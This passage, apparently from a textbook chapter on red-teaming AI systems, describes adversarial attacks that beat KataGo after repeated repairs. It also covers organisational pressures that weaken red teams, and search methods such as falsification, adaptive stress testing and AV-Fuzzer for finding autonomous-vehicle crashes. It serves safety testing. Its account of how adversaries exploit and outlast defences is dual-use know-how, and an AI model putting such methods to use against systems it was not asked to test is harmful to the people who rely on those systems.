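In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their adversary was another program, which could only place stones or pass. The rules of Go limited its moves and decided who won. But it could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo and feed any position into KataGo's neural network, although it had no access to the network's internal numbers.

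The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version that didn't look ahead, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then acted as the blue team and added a rule against early passing. The same adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program, but further testing showed that the repair wasn't perfect.

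Researchers trained a new adversary against the repaired version of KataGo, a Go program. The adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured all of it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 95.7% of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Amateurs could still beat the adversary, because it played Go badly except when exploiting KataGo.

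From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games in positions where this attack was under way. The old adversary soon won almost no games, but after further training against the improved program, it won 47%.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. They attacked later versions from KataGo's own training, ran nine rounds of their own attacks and repairs, and built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. The table compares how often the old attack won after each repair with how often a new attack won. The figures in brackets show the number of positions the defending program examined per move. Examining more positions makes the program harder to beat, so only rows with similar figures are comparable.

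| Defence | Old attack wins | New attack wins |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0% | 95.7% (4,096) |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| More of the same training, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | under 5% (256) | 42% (65,536) |
| Different kind of network | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

In every case, a blue team that repeated the old attack would have been badly misled. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People who understand the trick can easily avoid them, but KataGo apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning what made rings dangerous. Another attack instead induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

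In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new adversaries to its training. Another adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

The repairs helped by increasing the computing power an attack needed. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary that had never seen the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. It won 81% of games when the defended program searched 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions it won only 4%, and more training no longer helped. A red team should therefore report how much computing power an attack needed before and after the repair.

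Finding new attacks takes much more computing power than learning to beat known ones, 18 times as much over the nine rounds. If the ratio for a taxi is at all similar, a company that splits its budget equally between the teams will have repaired every flaw it knows about long before the red team has searched properly for others.

Hiding the program from attackers would only partly protect it. The ring adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program online in more than 90% of games, without help from a computer. An attacker could likewise look for a weakness in one taxi company's publicly available software and try to exploit it in a competitor's car.

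### Bird or bicycle

The rules of Go define which moves are legal. For pictures, researchers usually limit how much the adversary can change the image instead, which excludes stickers that drivers would ignore. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that would have dropped this limit and let people judge the pictures.

The blue teams would submit programs that label a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. The red teams could submit any picture, including altered, rotated or new photographs. An attack would succeed if every human judge agreed that the picture clearly showed a bird and the program labelled it "bicycle", or the other way round. One such mistake would break the program. A red team couldn't win with a blurred picture or an odd drawing, because the judges would disagree about it.

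The rules addressed most of the organisational questions in advance:

- Access: red teams would get the complete program, including its training code.
- Service: a program would have to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, so that it couldn't win by always abstaining.
- Old attacks: a new program would have to withstand every earlier successful picture before it could enter.
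- Rewards: half of the prize money would go to the first program that survived for 90 days, and the other half to the teams that broke programs.
- Disputes: blue teams could appeal against the judges' decisions, a review board would choose which programs were eligible for prizes, and nobody connected with the contest could win one.

Human agreement is a much better limit for this purpose than a maximum change in brightness. It allows a sticker on a stop sign but excludes a picture of a tree substituted for the sign. It is also slow, since people have to look at every attack, and each red team could submit only ten pictures a day. It covers only obvious cases, so a program that fails on every half-hidden bicycle could win, even though taxis encounter them all the time.

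The significance of surviving for 90 days would also have depended on how hard the attackers tried. At ten pictures a day, each team would have had 900 over the 90 days, which is plenty if good researchers choose them carefully, but not if nobody thinks the prize is worth the effort.

The full contest, with its 90-day test, apparently never took place. The organisers first wanted to see a program withstand three fixed attacks in a warm-up round. A standard network from Google Brain scored 98.8% on unaltered pictures but only 2.5% under one of these attacks, according to the October 2018 leaderboard on GitHub's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* page. By April 2020, Chongli Qin and colleagues claimed to have solved the warm-up. The organisers were checking this claim and preparing the full contest, according to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms. The project's files last changed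 on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples* page.

The contest provides a useful set of rules, but it doesn't show whether a blue team could win under them. The warm-up can't show this either, because Brown and colleagues expected many entries to do well against the three known attacks and fail against others. This later happened in Go.

### How organisations weaken their own tests

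Who has power over the red team often matters more than the rules. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who tested generative AI (programs that produce text, pictures or other media) or worked closely with people who did. Several did the work of both teams. One described a day of looking up new threats, planning and carrying out attacks, and then writing recommendations for fixing what he had found.

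Merging the red and blue teams saves money and gets findings to the right people quickly. For a small company it may be the only option. But one tester explained that people who know how the developers trained a program tend to look for errors along the same lines and become less creative. Testers who have to repair what they find also have a reason to find fewer errors.

Even a separate red team can be too weak. In one project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. On the fifth day, one tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team broke into a weather-forecasting system and paused the sensors connected to it. The flaw was in the basic design, and the defenders couldn't repair it. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

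These managers may have been acting rationally. Most of the people interviewed said that red teaming began only after the developers had built the software, and sometimes just before its release. At that point, a serious finding means a delay and an expensive redesign, while a weak test has no consequences until something goes wrong. The taxi company should therefore involve the red team early, and should not let the manager responsible for the launch date decide when the attacks end.

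The interviews show that these problems occur, but not how common they are. The researchers recruited some participants through others, and more than half of those interviewed had less than a year of experience. The participants also tested for harmful content and hacking, not for car crashes. But the pressure to launch on time is not specific to chatbots.

Some of the tests were also easy to prepare for. One expert described receiving a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and writing prompts to see whether a program would repeat any of them. A blue team with the same list can block every term, and the program will pass even if it expresses the same ideas in other words. The red team can partly prevent this by withholding some of its findings. If it knows 20 ways to hide a stop sign from the taxi, it can give the blue team ten and use the other ten to check the repair. If the taxi now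 resists the first ten but not the others, the blue team has fixed only the examples it was given. Even if the taxi resists all 20, the red team still needs to search for new ways to hide the sign.

Rewarding the red team by the number of failures creates a different problem, because testers can earn more by repeating an easy failure than by looking for a rare one. Suppose the company pays €500 per failure. A tester who discovers that a strip of tape hides a stop sign can repeat the trick at 40 junctions and earn €20,000, while a colleague who spends a month on a rare fault in the brakes earns €500. The report then contains 41 failures with two causes, and the brake fault, which is more dangerous, is easy to overlook.

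Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that organisations should track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused new ones, rather than aim to collect as many clever "gotcha" flags as possible. Paying the red team for distinct causes, weighted by severity, would bring its interests closer to that aim. The referee would have to decide which failures share a cause, and the testers will sometimes dispute the decision. A flat fee for the agreed hours avoids the dispute by removing the reward for finding anything, so it works best with testers who care about their reputation.

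## Searching for failures within the limits

A tester might think of 20 ways to hide a stop sign, but nobody can list everything that an adversary model allows the surrounding traffic to do. Red teams therefore also use programs that generate test drives, run them in a simulator and use the results to choose the next ones.

### Turning a requirement into a number

Such a search has four parts: the system (here the taxi's driving software), the disturbances the red team may introduce, the simulator and the requirement. The adversary model sets the range of the disturbances, for example how hard the car in front may brake. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the arrangement as $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the sequence of disturbances, $\mathbf{s}$ is the resulting sequence of positions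 and speeds, and $f$ is the simulator with the taxi inside it.

Even a simple adversary has too many options for engineers to test them all. If the car in front chooses between three accelerations every half second, a 20-second trip has $3^{40}$ versions, or about 12 billion billion. The taxi probably passes nearly all of them, and a bare "pass" doesn't help engineers decide where to look next. They therefore write the requirement as a function that returns a margin (called "robustness" in the literature), which is positive if the taxi met the requirement and negative if it violated it.

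The margin for the requirement "always keep 5 metres from other vehicles" is the smallest distance minus 5 metres. The table shows two short trips.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance on trip A (m) | 12 | 9 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 7 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Distance on trip B (m) | 12 | 8 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 6 | 9 | −0.8 |

Trip B fails. Trip A passes by only 80 centimetres, so small changes to it are more promising than changes to a trip with a margin of 6 metres.

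For the requirement "get within 10 metres of the destination at some point in the next 100 seconds", the margin is 10 metres minus the taxi's shortest distance from the destination in that time, because the taxi only has to get that close once. If the taxi has to meet two requirements at once, the combined margin is the smaller of the two margins.

When margins with different units are combined, the choice of units can change which failure the search looks for. Suppose the taxi is 1 metre above its minimum distance and 3 km/h below its speed limit. Because 1 is the smaller number, the search works on reducing the distance. If an engineer switches to metres per second, the speed margin becomes 0.83, and the search works on making the taxi speed instead. Corso and colleagues mention rescaling the quantities as a remedy, but this requires knowing the range of each quantity in advance.

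### Any failure or the most likely one

Corso and colleagues distinguish three aims. Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system violate the requirement. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable such sequence. The third aim is to estimate the overall probability of failure, which matters mainly for what a buyer can conclude when a system passes.

Falsification suits tests against attackers because their moves have no reliable probabilities. For ordinary traffic and weather, the most likely failure is usually the most useful one to repair.

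### Falsification step by step

In its simplest form, falsification treats the margin as a quantity to minimise:

1. Choose a random sequence of disturbances within the limits.
2. Simulate the trip and compute the margin.
3. Change the sequence slightly and simulate it again.
4. Keep the new sequence if its margin is lower, and otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Repeat until the margin is negative or the time runs out.

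This procedure can get stuck before it finds a failure. Suppose the taxi copes when the car in front brakes very hard but fails when it brakes moderately, because the taxi's software mistakes moderate braking for a brief slowdown. If the search starts with hard braking, slightly gentler braking gives the taxi more room and raises the margin, so the program goes back to the hard braking every time.

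Simulated annealing, one of the methods in the survey, therefore sometimes accepts a worse sequence. If the margin rises from $c$ to $c'$, the program accepts the change with probability $e^{-\beta(c'-c)}$. With $\beta = 2$, it accepts a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 metres 37% of the time. Engineers can increase $\beta$ during the search so that the program explores widely at first and accepts fewer worse sequences later.

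The program also has to stay within the adversary model. One way is to pick a random direction in which to change the disturbances, calculate how far they can move in that direction before breaking a limit, and choose a point within that range. Every test drive then stays within the limits, so the referee doesn't have to throw out results afterwards.

### Adaptive stress testing

A program that looks for the lowest margin tends to find spectacular crashes, even if they are improbable. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely failure.

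They treat the test as a sequence of decisions. At each time step, an adversary program observes the state $s$ of the simulation, meaning the positions and speeds of everything in it. It chooses a disturbance $x$, the simulator moves forward one step, and the adversary receives a reward. Over many trips, it learns which choices lead to the highest total reward. This trial-and-error method is called reinforcement learning. The reward is

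$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the trip ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the trip ends without a failure} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

The constant $R_E$ is a bonus for causing a failure, and $d$ measures how far the trip was from failure. The last line is a penalty for improbable moves. The logarithm of a probability is zero if the event is certain and negative otherwise, so the adversary loses 2.3 points for a one-in-ten move and 6.9 for a one-in-a-thousand move. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the smallest total penalty is also the most probable one.

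Suppose the car in front makes one move per second for ten seconds. On each move, it drives normally with probability 0.976, slows moderately with probability 0.01 and slows sharply with probability 0.001. These probabilities come from *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020), which used them for shorter time steps. The rest of the example is invented. The requirement is again to keep 5 metres away, and $R_E$ is 100.

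| Trip | Moves of the car in front | Margin | Probability | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | two separate moderate slowdowns | −0.3 m | 1 in 12,000 | 90.6 |
| Violent | three sharp slowdowns at the end | −4 m | 1 in 1.2 billion | 79.1 |
| Uneventful | normal driving throughout | +7 m | 78% | −7.2 |

A search for the lowest margin returns the violent trip, while adaptive stress testing returns the gentle one, which is almost 100,000 times as likely. This works only if the bonus $R_E$ is large. If it were 0, the gentle trip would score −9.4, lower than the score of the uneventful trip, so the adversary would learn to do nothing.

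The result depends on how accurate the probabilities are. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer chose theirs by hand because they had no driving data. The example also treats each second as independent, although a driver who is braking sharply will probably still be braking a second later. If each further second of sharp braking has a probability of 0.9 once the driver has started, the violent trip becomes about eight times as likely as the gentle one, and the search returns it instead. Lee and colleagues let the probabilities depend on the current state, so engineers can include such habits if they know about them.

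The reward also doesn't depend on how bad a failure is. Every violation of the requirement earns the same bonus, whether the taxi comes within 4.7 metres of another car or hits it. If the company cares mostly about collisions, it should make "no collision" the requirement.

### How the adversary searches

Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in many Go programs. The search builds a tree whose branches are the adversary's possible moves. On each simulated trip, it follows the branches until it reaches a situation not yet in the tree. It adds this situation, finishes the trip with random moves, and uses the total reward to update its estimates for the moves it made.

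To choose between known moves, the program adds a bonus of $c\sqrt{\log N / n}$ to each move's average reward, where $N$ is the number of times it has been in this situation, $n$ is the number of times it has tried the move, and $c$ is a constant. With $c = 10$ and 100 visits, a move it has tried 90 times gets a bonus of 2.3, and one it has tried 10 times gets 6.8. The program then picks the second move unless its average is more than 4.5 points lower.

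A tree search needs to return to earlier situations, but many simulators keep their internal state hidden. Lee and colleagues got around this by having their adversary choose only the seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same trip, so the program can return to any earlier situation by replaying the seeds that led to it.

They needed this for ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, because they received it as a program whose workings they couldn't inspect. They simulated encounters between two or three aircraft, searched for the most likely near-collisions, and reported them to the team still developing the system. They also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, to look for encounters in which only the new system failed. The taxi company could use the same method to check whether a software update has introduced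 new failures.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020), the method found more failures than the baseline methods, and likelier ones. Two of the method's developers co-wrote the paper, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the moves. This found likelier driving failures more efficiently.

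A search for the single most likely failure may overlook other kinds. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer therefore estimate the probability of failure from every situation, working backwards from the failures. The adversary then picks each move in proportion to the move's probability times the probability of failure after it. Suppose the car in front has a 1% chance of slowing. Half of all trips fail if it slows, and one in 1,000 fails if it drives normally. The adversary makes the car slow 83% of the time. This method produces many different failures, and the likely ones turn up most often.

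This requires a manageable number of situations. In the simulation, each car can be in 900 states, so two cars have 810,000 combinations and five have about 590 trillion. The method therefore analyses the system's car with one other car at a time and trains a neural network to combine the results. It found more failures than the baselines with both two and five cars.

### Adversaries that respond to the system

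Falsification usually produces a fixed sequence of actions, such as "brake in the third second, then change lanes". After a software update, the taxi may be somewhere else in the third second, so the red team has to search again. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) instead train an adversary that reacts to what the system does.

They illustrate this with a game in which a ghost chases Pac-Man around a grid. A fixed sequence of moves, such as up three times and left twice, may trap Pac-Man from one starting position but is useless from another. A trained ghost chooses each move based on where both of them are. The rules forbid it from jumping straight to Pac-Man's square, since that would make the game trivial.

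Qin and colleagues build such limits into the reward. If the adversary keeps to all of them, its reward depends on how clearly the system violated its requirement. If it breaks any, it receives a penalty that grows with the rank of the most important limit it broke. It therefore can't gain by breaking an important limit to keep a minor one.

On a four-by-four grid, the trained ghost caught Pac-Man from 68% of starting positions, compared with about 10% for ghosts that moved at random. The researchers then changed the game without retraining the ghost. It still succeeded from 70% of positions on a five-by-five grid, and from 73% on the original grid when Pac-Man could move three or four squares at a time instead of two. On a ten-by-ten grid, it succeeded from only 9%, though random movement achieved just 0.3%. Qin and colleagues also trained ghosts on a ten-by-ten grid, which succeeded from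 between 78% and 89% of the sampled positions when tested on finer versions of that grid. But these ghosts had trained against a Pac-Man that moved one square at a time instead of two, so it isn't clear how much of the drop to 9% came from the old ghost playing badly on the larger grid and how much from a faster Pac-Man being harder to catch there.

They also prove that an attack still works after small changes to the system. Suppose the taxi is required to stay at least 5 metres from other cars and the adversary forces it to within 3 metres of one, a margin of −2 metres. If an update changes the distances on that trip by less than 2 metres, the taxi still violates the requirement. Larger changes may prevent the violation.

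Researchers trained a leading car in a driving simulator to make the car behind it violate its minimum following distance. The leading car had to keep its own speed within set limits, and it succeeded in about 55% of trips after roughly two hours of training. In another test, a car that changed lanes caused a collision in 71% of trips after two and a half hours of training, and in 76% after more than nine. This car had to be ahead of the other car when it merged, because otherwise it could always cause a crash by driving into the other car's side.

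The taxi company can rerun an old adversary as an easy first check after each update. If the adversary still wins, the engineers know within minutes that they have more work to do. If it loses, the red team should train a new one, because the repaired Go programs beat their old adversaries and then lost to new ones.

### AV-Fuzzer's five types of fault

In *AV-FUZZER*, Li, Li and colleagues tested Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in a detailed simulator. Their program controlled when the surrounding cars accelerated, braked and changed lanes. It measured safety as the distance the car Apollo was driving could travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needed to stop.

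AV-Fuzzer uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates evolution. It starts with a set of random test drives, favours the more dangerous ones, swaps cars between them and randomly changes some of the cars' manoeuvres. If a drive comes close to a crash, the program searches similar drives more intensively. If it makes no progress for several rounds, it restarts with drives as different as possible from those it has already tried.

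The team ran each method for ten hours on a motorway and ten in a city. AV-Fuzzer found 13 crashes, adaptive stress testing found five, and random search found one. The team sorted AV-Fuzzer's crashes into five types by cause. In one type, Apollo failed to predict that an overtaking car would cut in, and in another, that a slow car in the next lane would drift into its path. Even after 200 hours, adaptive stress testing had found only two of the five types, and random search one.

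The difference between 13 and five crashes is weak evidence that one method is better. If crashes occur independently, two equally good methods would split 18 crashes at least this unevenly about one time in ten. The difference in types is more convincing, because the other methods didn't match AV-Fuzzer even with ten times as much time. AV-Fuzzer found 46 more crashes in the following 180 hours, all of the same five types. This suggests that it had already found most of the types it could find in these two settings, though a different method or another road might still reveal more. AV-Fuzzer's designers sorted the crashes into types themselves, and a different way of grouping them might have changed the numbers.

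The setup also favoured a method that learns from few trips. Each simulation took 3.6 minutes on average, so 20 hours allowed only about 330, and reinforcement learning often needs far more.

### When random search does just as well

*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) made a more careful comparison. It repeated a 2023 experiment by Haq and colleagues, in which the reinforcement-learning method MORLOT had found more violations than random search. Both studies tested TransFuser, a neural network that drives a simulated car, on three short routes. The adversary controlled a car in front, a pedestrian and the weather. Giamattei and colleagues ran each method 20 times per route, for four hours each time.

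They noticed that the original software measured collisions differently for the two methods. The simulator often registered a collision while the calculated distance between the vehicles was still slightly above zero. The software counted these collisions for MORLOT but not for random search. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

| Method | Straight road | Left turn | Right turn |
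|---|---|---|---|
| MORLOT | 6.2 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Random search, original measurement | 1.7 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| Random search, same measurement as MORLOT | 6.2 | 15.4 | 5.3 |

When both methods were measured the same way, MORLOT's advantage disappeared. It stored what it had learned in a table with one row for each exact situation, but the same situation almost never occurred twice. It also spent much of its time trying to make the car hit fixed objects such as traffic lights. The car often passed close to them, so the rewards were high, but neither method produced such a collision.

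Giamattei and colleagues then trained a neural network with a single goal, to cause a collision with the car in front. It caused about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight road and the right turn, but did worse on the left turn. The reward increased as the two cars got closer, so the adversary learned to steer the front car back towards the other one, which on the left turn rarely caused a collision. A margin can guide a search towards near misses that never become failures, and the red team should check for this when a search keeps lowering the average margin without finding any failures.

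More collisions didn't necessarily mean more kinds of fault. On all three routes, TransFuser failed when the front car stopped while partly blocking the lane, most often after hitting an obstacle. The trained adversary mainly became better at producing this situation. Judged by the number of failures, it would seem twice as good as random search, but engineers would learn much the same from either.

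Random search is a sensible baseline for any red team. It is easy to program, and a more complicated method should beat it over repeated runs when both get the same time and are measured the same way.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends partly on how long each simulation takes. A simulator that takes a thousandth of a second per trip can run 72 million trips in 20 hours, enough for most kinds of reinforcement learning. One that takes 3.6 minutes per trip can run only about 330, so the red team should use a method that makes good use of few results, such as AV-Fuzzer's.

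The red team can also combine a fast, crude simulator with a slow, accurate one. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) lets the adversary explore in the crude simulator and move to the accurate one once it has learned enough. Results from the accurate simulator then correct the crude one, and the program discards any failure that could not happen in the accurate one. Beard and Baheri tested this only on a four-by-four grid, where the crude simulator modelled the effect of puddles incorrectly. *SimFusion* (2026) combines simulators to test automated driving, and *DreamTest* (2026) replaces the simulator with a learned model of the world.

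The number of disturbances also matters. If the red team can choose only when the car in front brakes and how hard, testing 100 values of each takes 10,000 trips, and a fast simulator can run them all. If several cars make a new choice every half second, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the trip. Reinforcement learning handles long trips better because it learns a rule for responding to each situation instead of storing whole sequences.

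The survey by Corso and colleagues explains that the methods need different kinds of access to the simulator. Path planning, the remaining method in the table, grows a tree of reachable situations until one of them is a failure.

| Method | What the simulator has to provide | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | the margin of a complete trip | struggles with long trips |
| Path planning | the current state, and a way to return to earlier ones | handles random events poorly |
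| Reinforcement learning | usually the current state, and a way to restart the trip | may need a great many trips |

All three treat the taxi's software as a black box, so an outside red team can use them without seeing the code. If the team can see inside a neural network, it can also calculate which change to a picture would most increase the network's error, as the attacks on image classifiers do. For a small enough network, engineers may be able to prove that no failure exists within the limits. A search that finds no failure can't prove this, because there may be one in a trip the team didn't test.

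## Separating useful failures from impossible tests

Engineers can rarely use a search program's list of crashes as it stands. In some crashes, another car drove into the taxi when the taxi had nowhere to go, which can happen even when the adversary is kept within sensible limits. Others come from errors in the simulator. Many are duplicates, like most of the crashes that AV-Fuzzer found in Apollo. The company therefore has to sort the list before the blue team starts repairs.

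### From a list of crashes to a list of faults

The red team and the referee can sort the crashes in five steps.

1. Replay. Run the trip again with the same software, starting positions and random seeds. If the crash doesn't recur, something outside the record affected it, such as the order in which two programs finished their calculations. It may still be a real fault, so the team should repeat the trip many times and count the crashes.
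2. Realism. Check that real vehicles and people could have moved as the simulated ones did. Then rerun the trip with a finer time step. If the crash disappears, the simulator probably caused it.
3. Avoidability. Put a reference in the taxi's place, such as a model driver, and see whether it crashes too.
4. Responsibility. Identify which requirement the taxi broke and what else contributed. If a driver runs a red light in full view of the taxi and the taxi doesn't brake, the other driver caused the danger, but the taxi still failed, because a competent driver would have stopped.
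5. Grouping. Put crashes with the same cause together, and keep the clearest example of each.

Checks for realism can wrongly reject realistic driving. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) limit the adversary's car to 7 m/s² of acceleration or braking, 3 m/s² sideways, and 12.65 m/s³ of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Calculating jerk from recorded positions requires taking differences three times. With ten positions per second, errors of about a centimetre grow to roughly 20 m/s³, so even a smooth drive would exceed the limit. The researchers therefore smooth the positions before calculating jerk.

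### Searching for a way out

The most direct way to show that a crash was avoidable is to find a path that avoids it. STRIVE, a program that Rempe, Philion and colleagues describe in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, searches for such a path after generating a crash. It starts from eight-second recordings of city traffic. A neural network trained on such traffic turns a short list of numbers for each vehicle into a plausible path. STRIVE changes these numbers until another vehicle hits the tested one, with a penalty for improbable driving. It then keeps the other vehicles on the paths that caused the crash and changes only the tested vehicle's numbers to search for a plausible path without a collision. If it finds none, it discards the case.

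Rempe and colleagues tested a simple rule-based planner, the part of the software that decides where to drive. The planner crashed in 1.2% of the original scenes and 27.4% of the altered ones, and STRIVE found ways to avoid 86.8% of the crashes in the altered scenes. The researchers had selected fewer than 500 promising scenes out of 1,200, so these crash rates don't apply to ordinary traffic.

A search can miss a way for the tested car to avoid a collision, because the program may have looked in the wrong place. Any solution it does find may depend on information that no driver has. STRIVE's search uses every other car's movements over the next six seconds, so its solution can have the tested car brake before the other car has begun to swerve.

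Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, limited this foresight by keeping the tested car on its original course until 0.6 seconds after the danger became observable. If the danger was a braking car ahead, the delay started when that car began to brake harder than 2 m/s², provided it continued for 0.4 seconds. The search for an escape still used the attacker's later moves, so the team added a cruder check in which the tested car only braked in its lane after the delay. This avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenes, which involved cut-ins and braking cars, and never required a deceleration above 2.0 m/s². The scenes were fair, but that is only a quarter of the deceleration in hard braking on a dry road, so they reveal little about emergencies.

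*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues) uses a test that needs less computation. It keeps a scene only if the car could safely follow the path it took in the original recording, with the same timing. This guarantees that the car can avoid a crash in every scene kept, but it also removes every scene in which the car would have to change its path or timing to do so, including many that a competent driver would handle.

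### Rewinding the simulation

In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) reran each simulated crash from shortly before it happened, with a different planner in control. The tested car drove behind another car at a junction without traffic lights. In one scene, a third car turned right across its path (in Japan, where traffic drives on the left), and in another, the third car came from the side. Trained programs drove the other two cars. Combining 50 of these programs with 300 starting arrangements gave 15,000 trips per scene.

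After a crash, they rewound the simulation by two seconds, their estimate of a minimum reaction time. They first tried up to 100 combinations of the planner's own settings, such as how wide an area in front of the car it watches. If none helped, they replaced the planner with a program that repeatedly sampled 30 actions and took the one with the lowest estimated risk of a crash. The other cars could react to the change instead of repeating their old paths.

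| Scene | Other drivers | Crashes | Avoided with other settings | Avoided only by the safer program | Not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Right turn | varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Crossing | similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Crossing | varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

With varied drivers, about a quarter of all crashes counted as unavoidable under this test. In some of them, another car had left its course and headed straight for the tested car. A better safety program might have avoided more crashes, since this one had learned its risk estimates from a car that drove at random.

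The method also helps engineers work out what to repair. In one crash, the car ahead stopped suddenly at a corner. The tested car braked, but it monitored too narrow an area and lost track of the stopped car, so it accelerated again and hit it. Monitoring a wider area would have prevented the crash, though it might make the planner brake for irrelevant cars elsewhere.

### Putting a model driver in the taxi's place

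Even if some program can find a way to avoid a crash, it may be unfair to expect a car to do the same. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the model driver from the UN's motorway regulation. This driver waits 0.75 seconds before braking and brakes at up to 6 m/s². They rerun each crash with this driver in the tested car, while the adversary's car follows the same path as before.

Their generator, CARS, repeatedly selects the most threatening surrounding car and lets a trained adversary drive it. They describe this as building responsibility into scenario generation, but the published reward only encourages the adversary to approach the tested car and hit it quickly. It contains no term for the model driver, which they apply afterwards. The adversary's smooth driving probably explains much of the result, because a simplified adversary that drove less realistically caused far fewer avoidable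 crashes.

The table shows the percentage of crashes that three reference drivers would have avoided, and how often the adversary broke the realism limits. SafeSim and the interception program are other generators, and RSS is the model of reasonable care from the motorway example.

| Generator | UN model | Japanese model | RSS | Time steps beyond the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |
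| CARS, simplified | 45.2% | 35.5% | 53.2% | 27.4% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Rule-based interception | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.4% |

CARS caused 408 crashes in this test, of which the UN model driver would have avoided 362. All three reference drivers would have avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and 2.2% were unavoidable for all three. The remaining 24% were avoidable for some of the reference drivers but not others.

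STRIVE's 7.3% is far below the 86.8% that its designers reported. The two figures come from different crashes and use very different references. STRIVE's own search can steer and use information about the future, while the model driver can only brake along the tested car's original path. Rempe and colleagues found that STRIVE produced head-on crashes most often, and braking doesn't get a car out of the way of oncoming traffic. The inability to steer may also partly explain why the UN model avoided only 57.5% of the crashes that CARS caused on German roundabouts.

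Xiao and colleagues call 88.7% a lower bound on the share of avoidable crashes, because steering might have prevented some of the others. But that figure may be too high, because their formula subtracts the model driver's braking from the tested car's actual speed. If the tested car was already braking at 4 m/s² and the model driver adds 6, the replayed car brakes at 10 m/s², which is more than the model driver's limit.

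### Avoidable for whom

Suppose the taxi is travelling at 50 km/h, can brake at 8 m/s² and takes one second to react. On three different trips, it hits pedestrians who step out 25, 20 and 14 metres ahead of it. A model driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds needs 22.5 metres to stop, and a rival company's car that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs 16.2. A planner that knows the future starts braking before the pedestrian appears.

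| Pedestrian appears at | Planner that knows the future | Rival's car | Model driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | avoids | avoids | avoids |
| 20 m | avoids | avoids | hits |
| 14 m | avoids | hits | hits |

The taxi therefore has one, two or three avoidable failures, depending on the reference. The model driver is the right reference for deciding whether the taxi meets a legal standard. The rival's car shows what current technology can do, so it is more useful to engineers who want to improve the taxi. The planner that knows the future is too demanding for either purpose, but a thorough search with it can identify tests that are very probably impossible.

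### A car that approached too fast

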